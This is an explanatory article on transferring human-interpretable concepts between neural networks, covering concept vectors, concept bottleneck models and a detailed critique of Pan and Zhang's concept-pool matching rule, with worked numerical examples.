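# Transferring human-interpretable concepts from one dataset to models trained on another

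## What a concept in a neural network is, and what it means to transfer one

A concept is a property that people can recognise and a model represents, such as "striped" or "shows a bone spur". Concept transfer is the reuse of a concept in a new model or on new data. Neural networks that classify images compute thousands of intermediate numbers, and some of them correlate with a concept closely enough that a person can name them. Confirming that a name is accurate takes labelled images and somebody's time, so engineers would like to keep the result when the data change or a new network replaces the old one.

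Whether the new model predicts well is a separate question from whether its concepts still match their names, though people often confuse the two. A network can predict correctly using concepts that no longer match their names. It can also preserve the concepts' meanings but perform poorly because the task requires more concepts than it has.

A neural network that names the animal in a photograph consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The first list holds the pixels, and the last holds one score per species. The numbers a layer computes for a given photograph are its activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. The layers before the last one form the backbone, which turns a photograph into a fixed-length list of activations. Engineers often keep the backbone unchanged and train only a new last layer for a new task.

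In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a name together with the set of objects it fits, where each determines the other. People explain "red", for example, by using the word or by pointing at red things. Because a model is rarely certain, the set becomes a function that gives the probability that an input belongs to it. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, counting only interpretable features that the model uses. The difference matters because an analyst may be able to read "striped" from a network's activations without knowing whether stripes influence its answers.

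### Units, directions and learned features

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested units against a large collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, marked the regions above that level, and compared those regions with the outlines for every concept. The score is the area shared by the marked regions and the outlines, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score passed 0.04. This is a low threshold, but human raters agreed with 71% of the resulting labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written.

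The same team then rotated the activations of that layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. This reduced the number of distinct concepts that had their own unit by 80%. The rotation need not change the network's predictions, because the next layer can undo it. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a test of this in which a network with retrained upper layers reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on the originals. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a particular unit still represents a concept.

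Many researchers later gave up on single units for another reason, which is that one unit can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a unit in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and argued that such mixtures are common. Other researchers now dispute this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, retrained the same kind of image model with architectural improvements and judged 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some are genuinely mixed.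 If these results hold up, single units represent concepts better than the field had assumed, but each unit is still specific to one network.

A concept can also be a direction that runs across many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the standard recipe. For "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations $f(x)$ at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the vector $v$ perpendicular to that surface, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector, or concept vector. The score of a new photograph is the length of its activations along that vector:

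$$s(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The example photographs can come from anywhere, and most transfer methods depend on this. A small number may be enough. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 images from a search engine, and *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used 50 pairs per concept.

The recipe returns a vector even for two sets of random images. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs. For each fit they compute the share of, say, zebra photographs for which a small step along $v$ raises the network's score for "zebra". They discard the vector if these shares do not differ reliably from one half. This test partly meets the stricter definition of a concept, because it checks whether the direction affects the network's answer. It gives less evidence that the vector's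 name is right. When the same team used a "CEO" vector to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector had captured suits as well as executives, and a "striped" vector fitted on zebras and tigers could just as easily capture fur.

Both methods so far start from a concept someone has already thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It is a second, smaller network in which an encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of features and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is trained to rebuild the activations closely while keeping only a few features active for any input. Early versions added a penalty on the size of the features. The variant that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) builds on keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The decoder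 is usually linear, so each feature has its own direction, much like a concept vector.

A person still has to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what to call it. Sharma (2026) did this for an aircraft classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Several features matched recognisable parts of the planes, but others remained mixtures, and the features located things only coarsely within the image.

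### Models that predict concepts first

An engineer can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. In 2009, Lampert and colleagues, working on animals, and Kumar and colleagues, working on faces, built classifiers that predicted named attributes first and the class second. Networks that went straight from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks.

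In a concept bottleneck model, one part, $g$, predicts a list of concepts from the image $x$, and a second part, $h$, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is $h(g(x))$. Each training example consists of an image, its concept labels and its task label. Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts: training $h$ on the true concept labels, training it on the predictions of an already trained $g$, and training both parts jointly to minimize the task error plus the concept error multiplied by a weight λ.

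Task accuracy is the share of final labels that a model predicts correctly, and concept accuracy is the share of its concept predictions that match the true concept labels. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model got about 3% of the attributes wrong, against 9% for concept vectors fitted to the ordinary network after training. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical signs as concepts, the joint model was slightly better than the ordinary one at grading arthritis.

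In the x-ray experiments, the model predicts the grade from the concepts alone, so a radiologist can correct a wrong concept and see the grade change. This usually helped a good deal, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a joint model with a very small λ, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, because the second part of the model had learned to use numbers that had clinical names but meant something else. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a general form of this fault, in which concept scores trained together with the label contain information about the label beyond whether each concept is present.

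The original design requires concept labels for every training image, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that real training sets rarely have them. The model doesn't need these labels after training, but that doesn't help someone with a new dataset and no annotators. Much of the interest in transfer comes from this problem, since another dataset may already have the labels.

### What can be stored

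Suppose an engineer has found the concept "striped" in the animal classifier and now wants to use it for a catalogue of fabrics. The animal photographs are the source data, and the fabric catalogue is the target data. The next step depends on what the engineer kept from the first project.

| Stored form of "striped" | What it needs in the new setting |
|---|---|
| The whole animal classifier and the index of one unit | The old network, run on every fabric image |
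| A detector that takes raw images | Images in the format it expects |
| A concept vector | The same backbone, with the same weights, cut at the same layer |
| Labelled examples | A pass through the new network and a new linear fit |
| A verbal description | A person or a model that can turn words into scores |

A concept detector is any function from the raw input to a score for one concept. The first row of the table describes a detector, though a bulky one, and a concept vector packaged with its backbone is also a detector. The engineer can run any of these on the fabrics, whatever network the fabric project uses, because each detector includes everything needed to compute its score from the raw input. A concept pool is a stored collection of such detectors that a person has approved. The scores can still be wrong, since a detector may have learned to recognize fur instead of the intended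 concept.

A vector on its own is a list of numbers that refer to the units of one layer in one network. If the fabric network has 512 units at that layer and the animal network had 256, the score cannot even be computed. The more treacherous case is a new network with the same number of units, where the arithmetic goes through and the result is meaningless. The rotation experiment gives the cleanest illustration. Let the new activations be $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The new network can match the old one on every prediction, yet the old vector now gives $v \cdot Qf(x)$, which in general has nothing to do with stripes. The correct vector is $Qv$, because

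$$(Qv) \cdot (Qf(x)) = v \cdot f(x)$$

The vector $v$ alone does not determine $Q$, but anyone who kept the labelled photographs can fit a new vector without knowing $Q$. A concept bank, the usual term for a stored collection of concept vectors, may therefore hold the examples or words used to produce the vectors instead.

Storing a concept as words takes the least space but demands the most of the receiving model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtained a vector for "stripes" by feeding the word to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. This works only if the receiving model's backbone shares that space, and they warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a skin lesion. Descriptions that a language model writes for units it has examined may also be inaccurate, and a poor description can cause the wrong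 concept to be transferred even when the original concept was sound. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) recounts an early project that covered 307,200 neurons and scored each description by how well a second model could predict the neuron's activity from it. Only about 1,000 descriptions reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What changes in a transfer

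"Transfer" covers several changes, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links an image to its concepts stays the same, so a stripe is still a stripe whether it is on cotton or a zebra. Koh and colleagues tested such a shift by pasting each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then got 63% of species wrong and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. The error on the attributes was about 7%, which is not directly comparable because each attribute is a yes-or-no choice, while species are chosen from 200. Koh and colleagues explain the bottleneck models' advantage this way: many species share an attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. They do not expect the advantage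 for every set of concepts or every shift. It takes a separate test to show whether a learned concept is faithful, meaning that its scores on the target data match the true presence of the property.

The task labels may change, for example from species to types of weave. A bottleneck model then needs a new second part, but it can keep the first if "striped" and its other concepts are enough to tell the weaves apart.

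The engineer may change the old network's weights by continuing to train it on the new data. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* follows the 256 units of one layer as a network trained to recognise objects is retrained to recognise scenes. Only 139 units (54%) kept their concept, and one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. The retrained network was almost as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed these changes. Lighter retraining may preserve more concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned language models with those of the originals and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had.

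Finally, the architecture may change, and then no unit in the new network is the successor of any unit in the old one. The new network may lack the concept. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that had learned from colourless images. A larger network may also divide the concept among several units. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network has a single unit for cars where a larger one has separate units for many kinds of car. An engineer looking for "striped" in a larger fabric network might find separate units for pinstripes, ticking and awning stripes, and would have to decide which of them the old label was supposed to mean.

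## Storing features a person has approved and recognising them in a new network

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, proposed a way to reuse a person's approval of one network's units in later networks. While a network trains, a user looks at its units and approves the ones that make sense. A program stores a copy of each approved unit. When a later network learns a unit that behaves like one of the copies, the program approves it automatically. The experiment is small, and the step that recognises old units has a flaw that is obvious when tried with numbers, though it looks repairable.

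### When one system can interpret another

The method starts from a definition. Take two systems, A and B, that both accept an input $x$. B is δ-interpretable by A on $x$ if their outputs differ by less than a tolerance δ:

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(f^{(a)}(x),\, f^{(b)}(x)\big) < \delta$$

The distance can be whatever suits the outputs, such as the sum of absolute differences for lists of numbers.

Two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, so Pan and Zhang add a stricter version for cases where the intermediate results are visible. Every result that B computes on the way to its answer must then lie within δ of a corresponding result in A. A's results need not all match results in B, so a person could interpret a simple network even if most of what the person thinks has no counterpart in it. Tightening δ lowers $u$, the share of inputs on which B passes, so calling one system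 interpretable by another means little without both numbers.

Pan and Zhang call a network B completely human-interpretable if A is a person and B passes the test on every input with δ at or near zero. Nobody can run this test, because a person may recognise an input in endless ways, and nobody knows how to write those ways down as numbers to compare with a network's activations. In their example, a reader might see a handwritten 4 as an angled stroke with a vertical one across it, as a vertical stroke joined to a plus sign, or simply as a 4.

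So they replace the comparison by asking a user whether a unit corresponds to a meaningful concept. The user answers yes or no, without using δ or $u$. A network that passes this process has a user's approval, which is weaker than meeting the definition. The two quantities are used only later, when a program compares a new unit with a stored one.

### Training one layer at a time

The networks are convolutional. Each unit in a layer applies one small filter at every position of the image, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The user judges a unit by looking at its feature maps for a set of sample images.

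The program trains the whole network to predict the labels, then shows the user the first layer's units one by one. It freezes the weights of the units the user approves and trains everything else again, so that the rejected units may become recognisable. It repeats this until the user has approved every unit in the layer or a round brings no new approvals. It then freezes the layer and moves to the next, up to the last hidden layer. The layers above the current one keep training throughout, so that the features the user sees are useful for the task as well as recognisable.

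If the user approves nothing in a round, the stopping rule may leave rejected units in the layer, and the algorithm has no step that removes them. Whether the finished network is "completely" interpretable therefore depends on how the rounds went.

Two penalties push the unapproved units towards something a person might recognise. The full quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$$

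where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error. The sparsity penalty $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the average size of the layer's activations, so a unit pays for every image it responds to and does better by responding to few. The correlation penalty $\mathcal{L}_c$ discourages the network from learning an approved pattern twice. With $S$ for the approved units of the layer and $R$ for the rest, it is

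$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{|R|\,|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{k \in R} \big|\mathrm{Corr}(x_j, x_k)\big|$$

where $x_j$ collects unit $j$'s activations over the whole dataset. The paper prints the condition for this penalty the wrong way round, setting it to zero once the user has approved something. It must be zero while $S$ is still empty, when there is nothing to correlate with and the formula would divide by zero, and take the value above from the first approval onward. Pan and Zhang used $\lambda_s = 0.8$ and $\lambda_c = 0.1$.

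The correlation penalty has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Some distinct concepts occur together, as wheels and headlights do in photographs of traffic. Once the user has approved a wheel unit, the penalty makes a headlight unit harder to learn, so the concepts a layer learns depend partly on which ones the user approved first.

### Storing a unit and recognising it later

Pan and Zhang considered keeping the entire old network together with the position of each approved unit. They rejected this because networks for different datasets have different structures, which makes such a collection hard to manage, and because it stores a whole model for the sake of a few patterns. Instead they train a separate detector $g_c$ for each approved concept $c$. The detector takes the raw image and learns to reproduce the unit's activations on the source data, by minimising

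$$\frac{1}{M^*} \sum_{x^*} \mathrm{dist}\big(g_c(x^*),\, x^*_{i,j}\big)$$

over the $M^*$ source images, where $x^*_{i,j}$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $i$. The concept and its detector then go into the concept pool.

Training a detector is a roundabout way to store a first-layer unit. A 5×5 filter on a colour image has 75 weights and one bias, and saving those 76 numbers is enough to reproduce the unit exactly. Training a detector makes more sense for deeper units, whose activations depend on all the layers below them. In either case, the detector copies the unit rather than the concept, so if a unit the user approved as "striped" also responds to fur, the detector learns that response too. Nothing constrains the detector's output on images unlike the source data.

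When a new dataset arrives, the user trains a new network in the same layer-by-layer way, with one extra step. Before the program shows a unit to the user, it compares the unit with every detector in the pool. It accepts the unit if

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{dist}(g_c(x),\, x_{i,j}) < \delta\big] > u$$

for some concept $c$. The bracket counts 1 for each of the $M$ target images on which the unit and the detector agree to within δ. This is the earlier definition with the detector as system A and the new unit as system B, and unlike the version with a human being, a computer can evaluate it.

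The pool is not part of the loss, so it does not affect which features the new network learns before the comparison. The network must learn to detect vertical lines from scratch before the program can recognise that feature. Only the user's approval carries over, so the benefit of the pool is the human attention it saves, and an experiment would need to measure that saving. Methods built on concept banks work differently, since they feed stored concepts into the new classifier.

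### The experiment with coloured digits

Pan and Zhang used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a coloured variant they call CMNIST. To make CMNIST, they took the 1s, 4s and 7s and coloured each one red, green or blue at random, which gives nine classes such as "blue 1". They assumed that a person would need five patterns to tell these classes apart: the three colours, horizontal lines and vertical lines. They gave the CMNIST network one hidden layer with five units.

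From pictures of the feature maps, they judged that each unit had learned one of the five patterns. For a blue 1, the units for blue and for vertical strokes contributed most to the answer. The MNIST network had two hidden layers, of 10 and 20 units. They found units for lines at different angles in the first layer and units for some combinations of lines in the second, such as a corner that occurs in 2, 4 and 5. The network recognised a 2 from that corner at the bottom left, a horizontal line along the bottom and a sloping line across the middle. On unaltered images, both networks were as accurate as ordinary ones, at 98.6% for CMNIST and 98.4% for MNIST.

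The paper's only reported result on reuse is that the patterns saved from CMNIST were reused on MNIST. It doesn't report how many MNIST units matched a stored detector, how many questions the user was spared, or the result of the same training with an empty pool. It also omits the values of δ and $u$ and the architecture of the detectors.

The stored concepts cannot have saved the user much work. Three of the five were colours, which greyscale images lack, so only horizontal and vertical lines could carry over. If each matched one of the network's 30 hidden units, the user had two fewer units to judge. The rule allows several units to match the same detector, which would save more judgements, but the correlation penalty is meant to discourage such duplicates.

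The paper's numerical comparisons concern adversarial attacks, in which an attacker computes small pixel changes that mislead the network. They compare the full method with an ordinary network and with one that used the sparsity penalty alone. Under the weakest version of one attack, accuracy on CMNIST was 8.8% for the ordinary network, 19.0% with sparsity alone and 32.1% for the full method. On MNIST, it was 71.2%, 77.7% and 79.1%. These results don't isolate the effect of reuse, because the full method also differs from the sparse baseline in the user's approvals and the correlation penalty. The gain was larger on CMNIST, where there was no earlier dataset to reuse features from.

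The two networks are also incompatible as described. A CMNIST detector takes three colour channels, but an MNIST image has only one. The feature maps also differ in size, because the CMNIST layer moves its filter two pixels at a time and the MNIST layer moves its filter one pixel at a time. Without padding at the image edges, a CMNIST unit produces a 6×6 map and a first-layer MNIST unit produces a 12×12 map, so one must be resized before the distance between them can be calculated. Pan and Zhang must have resolved both mismatches, but the paper doesn't explain how.

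The method used to convert grey images to three colour channels would affect the outcome. The obvious method is to copy the grey image into the red, green and blue channels, which gives a white stroke equal amounts of all three colours. A "red" detector that only adds up red light would then fire on every stroke in the dataset. One that subtracts green and blue might never fire on the dataset, in which case it would perfectly match any unit that also never fires.

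### What the matching rule accepts

The same problem arises with concepts that are merely rare. Suppose $u$ is 0.9, a concept occurs in 50 of 1,000 target images, and the stored detector correctly gives 1 for those 50 images and 0 for the other 950. A unit that gives 0 for every image agrees with the detector on 95% of the images, which is above $u$, so the program accepts it as a unit for the concept.

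The table shows the rule applied to several imaginary units, with one number per image and δ set to 0.5. It also gives two alternative scores for each unit, its correlation with the detector and its overlap with the detector (the number of images on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is).

| Unit in the new network | Agreement (accepted above 90%) | Correlation | Overlap |
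|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on every image | 95.0% | undefined | 0% |
| Fires on 40 unrelated images | 91.0% | −0.05 | 0% |
| Fires on the right 50, at twice the strength | 95.0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Fires on the right 50 and on 60 others | 94.0% | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fires on 45 of the right 50 | 99.5% | 0.95 | 90% |
| Fires on 5 of the right 50 | 95.5% | 0.31 | 10% |

The rule accepts all six. It scores the silent unit above one that finds every instance but raises some false alarms, and it cannot distinguish the silent unit from a flawless one that is twice as strong. In general, if the detector fires on a share $p$ of the images and the unit fires on a share $q$, but never on the same image, they still agree on a share $1 - p - q$ of the images.

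Raising $u$ can exclude silent units, but $u$ must be at least $1 - p$, which differs between concepts. For a concept that occurs once in 1,000 images, $u$ must be at least 0.999, and a single disagreement would then disqualify a genuine match. The rule works much better for common concepts. If vertical strokes appear in 700 of 1,000 digits, a silent unit agrees with the detector on only 300. The MNIST experiment may have avoided the problem for this reason, at least with its line detectors. A pool of medical signs or bird markings would not avoid it, since most of them are absent from most images.

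Pan and Zhang's training makes silent units more likely, because the sparsity penalty is lower when a unit responds to less. A user shown a page of blank feature maps would reject the unit, but the program checks the pool first, so the user never sees it. Several units can match the same detector, so one rare concept in the pool could lead the program to approve every silent unit in the layer.

The sparsity penalty also interferes with δ. If a layer's activations are divided by ten and the next layer's weights are multiplied by ten, the network's predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by nine tenths. No term in the loss counteracts this, so activations may keep shrinking throughout training. Once both the unit and the detector stay well below δ, they count as agreeing on every input.

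Comparing whole feature maps makes the problem worse if the distance is averaged over positions. If a stroke activates 10 of the 144 positions in a 12×12 map with strength 1, that map differs from a blank one by only 0.07 on average. With δ at 0.1, a unit that never activates would match even on images that contain the stroke.

Correlation fixes several of these faults. It ignores scale, so the unit at twice the strength gets a perfect score. It is undefined for a unit that never varies, which the program can treat as a failure to match. Pan and Zhang already compute correlations for their penalty, so the change would be small. If the maps differ in size, an engineer could keep only the largest activation in each map. This discards the location of the pattern but leaves one comparable number per image.

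The overlap column scores only the active images, which is the same idea as the area score that Bau and colleagues used to label units. The scored images must include every image on which either the unit or the detector is active. If they include only those on which the detector fires, a unit that is always on gets a perfect score. If the detector fires on no target image, there is nothing to score, and the program should pass the unit to the user.

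Neither score makes a match certain. If every striped fabric in the catalogue is blue, a unit for blue will correlate perfectly with a good "striped" detector. A detector that makes mistakes on the new images will match units that make the same mistakes, and only labels from another source can reveal this. A cautious engineer could use the pool to suggest a name and ask the user to confirm it. Checking the name against a few strongly activating images is slower than accepting it automatically, but quicker than working out what an unfamiliar unit does.

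The last row of the table is harder to judge because larger networks tend to form narrower units, and a unit that fires on 5 of 50 striped fabrics may be one of these, such as a unit for pinstripes. The original rule accepts it as "striped", but both repaired scores would probably reject it.

### Whether single units are worth storing

The procedure assumes that a network has units a person can approve. Pan and Zhang train networks to have such units, but their networks are tiny. For large networks trained in the ordinary way, estimates of how many neurons are interpretable have changed sharply. In an OpenAI project from 2023, about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative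 activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Better tools and newer models account for some of the change, but so do differences in definition. Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing.

One well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A user deciding whether to approve the neuron from its top images would probably have rejected it as incoherent. If the new reading is correct, the neuron was coherent and would respond to V shapes in another dataset, where the name "cats and cars" would be useless. The same report quotes doubters, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers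 the essay little more than a hunch.

Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A detector trained to copy all of that neuron's activations will also respond to steam engines. In a related model, Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations affect the output so little, it makes sense to match units on the images that activate them strongly, as an overlap score with a high threshold would do.

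*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this result comes from a single model. A test of 23 open models, with the same 2.9% allowance, found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The larger figure is 21.5% of that model's neurons, which implies a total of about 1.3 million. A user who spent ten seconds on each of these would need about 3,700 hours, so approving neurons by hand cannot extend to networks of this size, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

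Automatic descriptions are the likely substitute. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron they examined, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. But the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy. Random text rarely mentions anything striped or furry, so the test would not detect a description that said "striped" when it should have said "furry".

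Shone and Dunlap's defence of neurons supports the concept pool less than one might expect. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once, but they accept that a neuron may fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John" at all. A stored detector copies only the firing, so it would preserve the mixture of topics but lose the name that connects them. Shone and Dunlap also cite earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset used to produce them, so an explanation approved on one dataset may not hold when the unit is reused on another.

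Shone and Dunlap tested selected neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer who has labels is therefore probably better off storing a trained classifier, though a neuron may be good enough when there are no labels.

The alternatives to single units also have drawbacks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, which weakens the case for training a second network to find features. The evidence from image models is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier,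 with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. The components explained the network more completely, and explanations based on them were easier to interpret. AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata's experience with another old image model suggests that newer architectures might narrow the gap, but this would need checking for each network.

A stored direction with one name may have several effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. This result concerns changing a model's behaviour, and Hewitt grants that reading concepts with a linear classifier works well.

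A third possibility uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it can compare two networks whose layers have nothing in common. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, treat a concept as a set of input parts that affect the output only in combination. To measure the combined effect of the words in "green hand", meaning a beginner, they take the network's output with both words present, subtract the outputs with each word alone, and add back the output with neither. They report that networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar sets of these combinations. Because $n$ parts have $2^n$ possible combinations, the number of parts has to be small, and for three-dimensional shapes they worked with 8 to 10 labelled parts each. The method suits a motorbike with a seat and two wheels better than a texture such as "striped", which has no separate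 parts to remove.

An engineer could train the concept pool's detectors to copy directions or autoencoder features as easily as single units. The matching step, however, compares each stored detector with one unit of the new network at a time, so it will miss a concept that the network spreads over several units.

### Starting from examples instead of units

Approving units limits the user to what the network has already learned. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system that lets the user start with a concept and look for it. ConceptExtract cuts the images into patches, passes each patch through the network under study, and records the activations at one layer. It then displays the patches with similar ones close together. A user who notices a cluster of shadows on roads can label some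 patches as shadow and others as not shadow, and a small extractor network learns to turn the activations into a shadow score from 0 to 1.

The method relies on active learning, in which a program picks the unlabelled examples whose labels would improve the model most. After each round, the user sees the extractor's new scores and can filter the patches by score. Zhao and colleagues found it especially useful to label patches that the extractor had given confident but wrong scores, such as dark asphalt scored as shadow. They report that combining automatic selection with a browsable display produced accurate extractors with less labelling than random selection or standard active learning.

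They used the results to diagnose errors. One network had to find lost cargo on the road in driving scenes, and the extractor for shadow let them examine how it performed in shadowed areas. When they found concepts that harmed performance, they altered the training images to compensate, and the network improved. This is some evidence that the extracted concepts affected the network's performance and were not just visible to the user.

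The method takes more work per concept than approving units, because the user labels many patches instead of giving one verdict on a page of feature maps. But the user can ask for a concept that no single unit represents. Pan and Zhang cite a still earlier compromise from 2011, in which Parikh and Grauman searched for useful dividing surfaces in the data while training a second model to predict which of them people could name. Such a model could rank a new network's units so that the user sees the promising ones first.

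Like a concept vector, the extractor works only with the network and layer whose activations it reads, so it is less portable than one of Pan and Zhang's detectors. However, an engineer who keeps the labelled patches can train a new extractor for any later network without having to match units. The patches would also improve the matching rule for anyone who still uses it. With 50 patches a person has marked as shadow and 50 look-alikes marked as something else, a silent unit scores 50%, which is below any sensible threshold, however rare shadows are in the rest of the data.

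## Building a new classifier on concepts learned from outside images or from words

Pan and Zhang use their pool only to recognise some of the features a new network has already learned. Stored concepts can also serve as the inputs to a new classifier, so a property labelled in one dataset can help classify images from another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced this design in 2022 as the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, "post-hoc" because it adds a bottleneck to an already trained network. The target images need task labels but not concept labels.

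### From stored pictures to a classifier

Suppose an engineer wants to pick out deckchair canvas in the fabric catalogue. The engineer takes a trained backbone $f$, freezes its weights, and fits a concept vector $c_i$ for each stored concept from labelled pictures in other datasets. Every fabric photograph $x$ then gets one score per concept, calculated as for any concept vector:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

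A linear classifier $g$ learns to predict the label $y$ from these scores alone. With $N_c$ concepts and $K$ classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(f_C(x)),\, y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\Big(\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert w \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $w$ holds the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so almost all of the penalty falls on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Each class ends up with a short list of concepts that count for or against it. The concept vectors don't change during this training.

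A backbone with only two activations makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Say a photograph has activations (3, 1), the vector for "striped" is (2, 1) and the vector for "shiny" is (0, 2). The scores are

$$\text{striped: } \frac{3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1}{2^2 + 1^2} = 1.4 \qquad \text{shiny: } \frac{3 \times 0 + 1 \times 2}{0^2 + 2^2} = 0.5$$

If an image scores 1.4 for "striped" and 0.5 for "shiny", and the classifier for deckchair canvas has learned weights of 2 and −1 for those concepts, the total is 2 × 1.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.3, which counts in favour of canvas.

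Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this step a projection onto the space that the concept vectors span. But the formula computes each concept's score separately, which gives the right coefficients only if the vectors are at right angles, and these two are not. Rebuilding (3, 1) from them takes 1.5 of "striped" and −0.25 of "shiny", so the positive score for "shiny" comes entirely from the overlap between the vectors. The classifier's weights can compensate for this, but a person reading the scores may conclude that the canvas is shiny.

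Concept vectors are specific to one backbone, so an engineer who switches to another has to refit both the vectors and the classifier from the stored pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with their main picture bank, fitting vectors for CLIP's image encoder in some experiments and, in others, for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Accuracy with borrowed concepts

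That main bank held 170 concepts from Broden, the annotated image collection that Bau and colleagues had used to label units. The concepts included objects such as "dog", settings such as "snow", textures such as "stripes" and image qualities such as "blurriness". The tasks were to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and to recognise objects in the scenes of COCO-Stuff.

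For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight clinical signs as concepts, taken from Derm7pt, a dermatology dataset with concept labels. They used these signs to tell malignant from benign lesions in a second dataset, HAM10000, with a network already trained on HAM10000. They then used the same network and signs on a third dataset, ISIC, training the new classifier on 2,000 images and testing it on 500.

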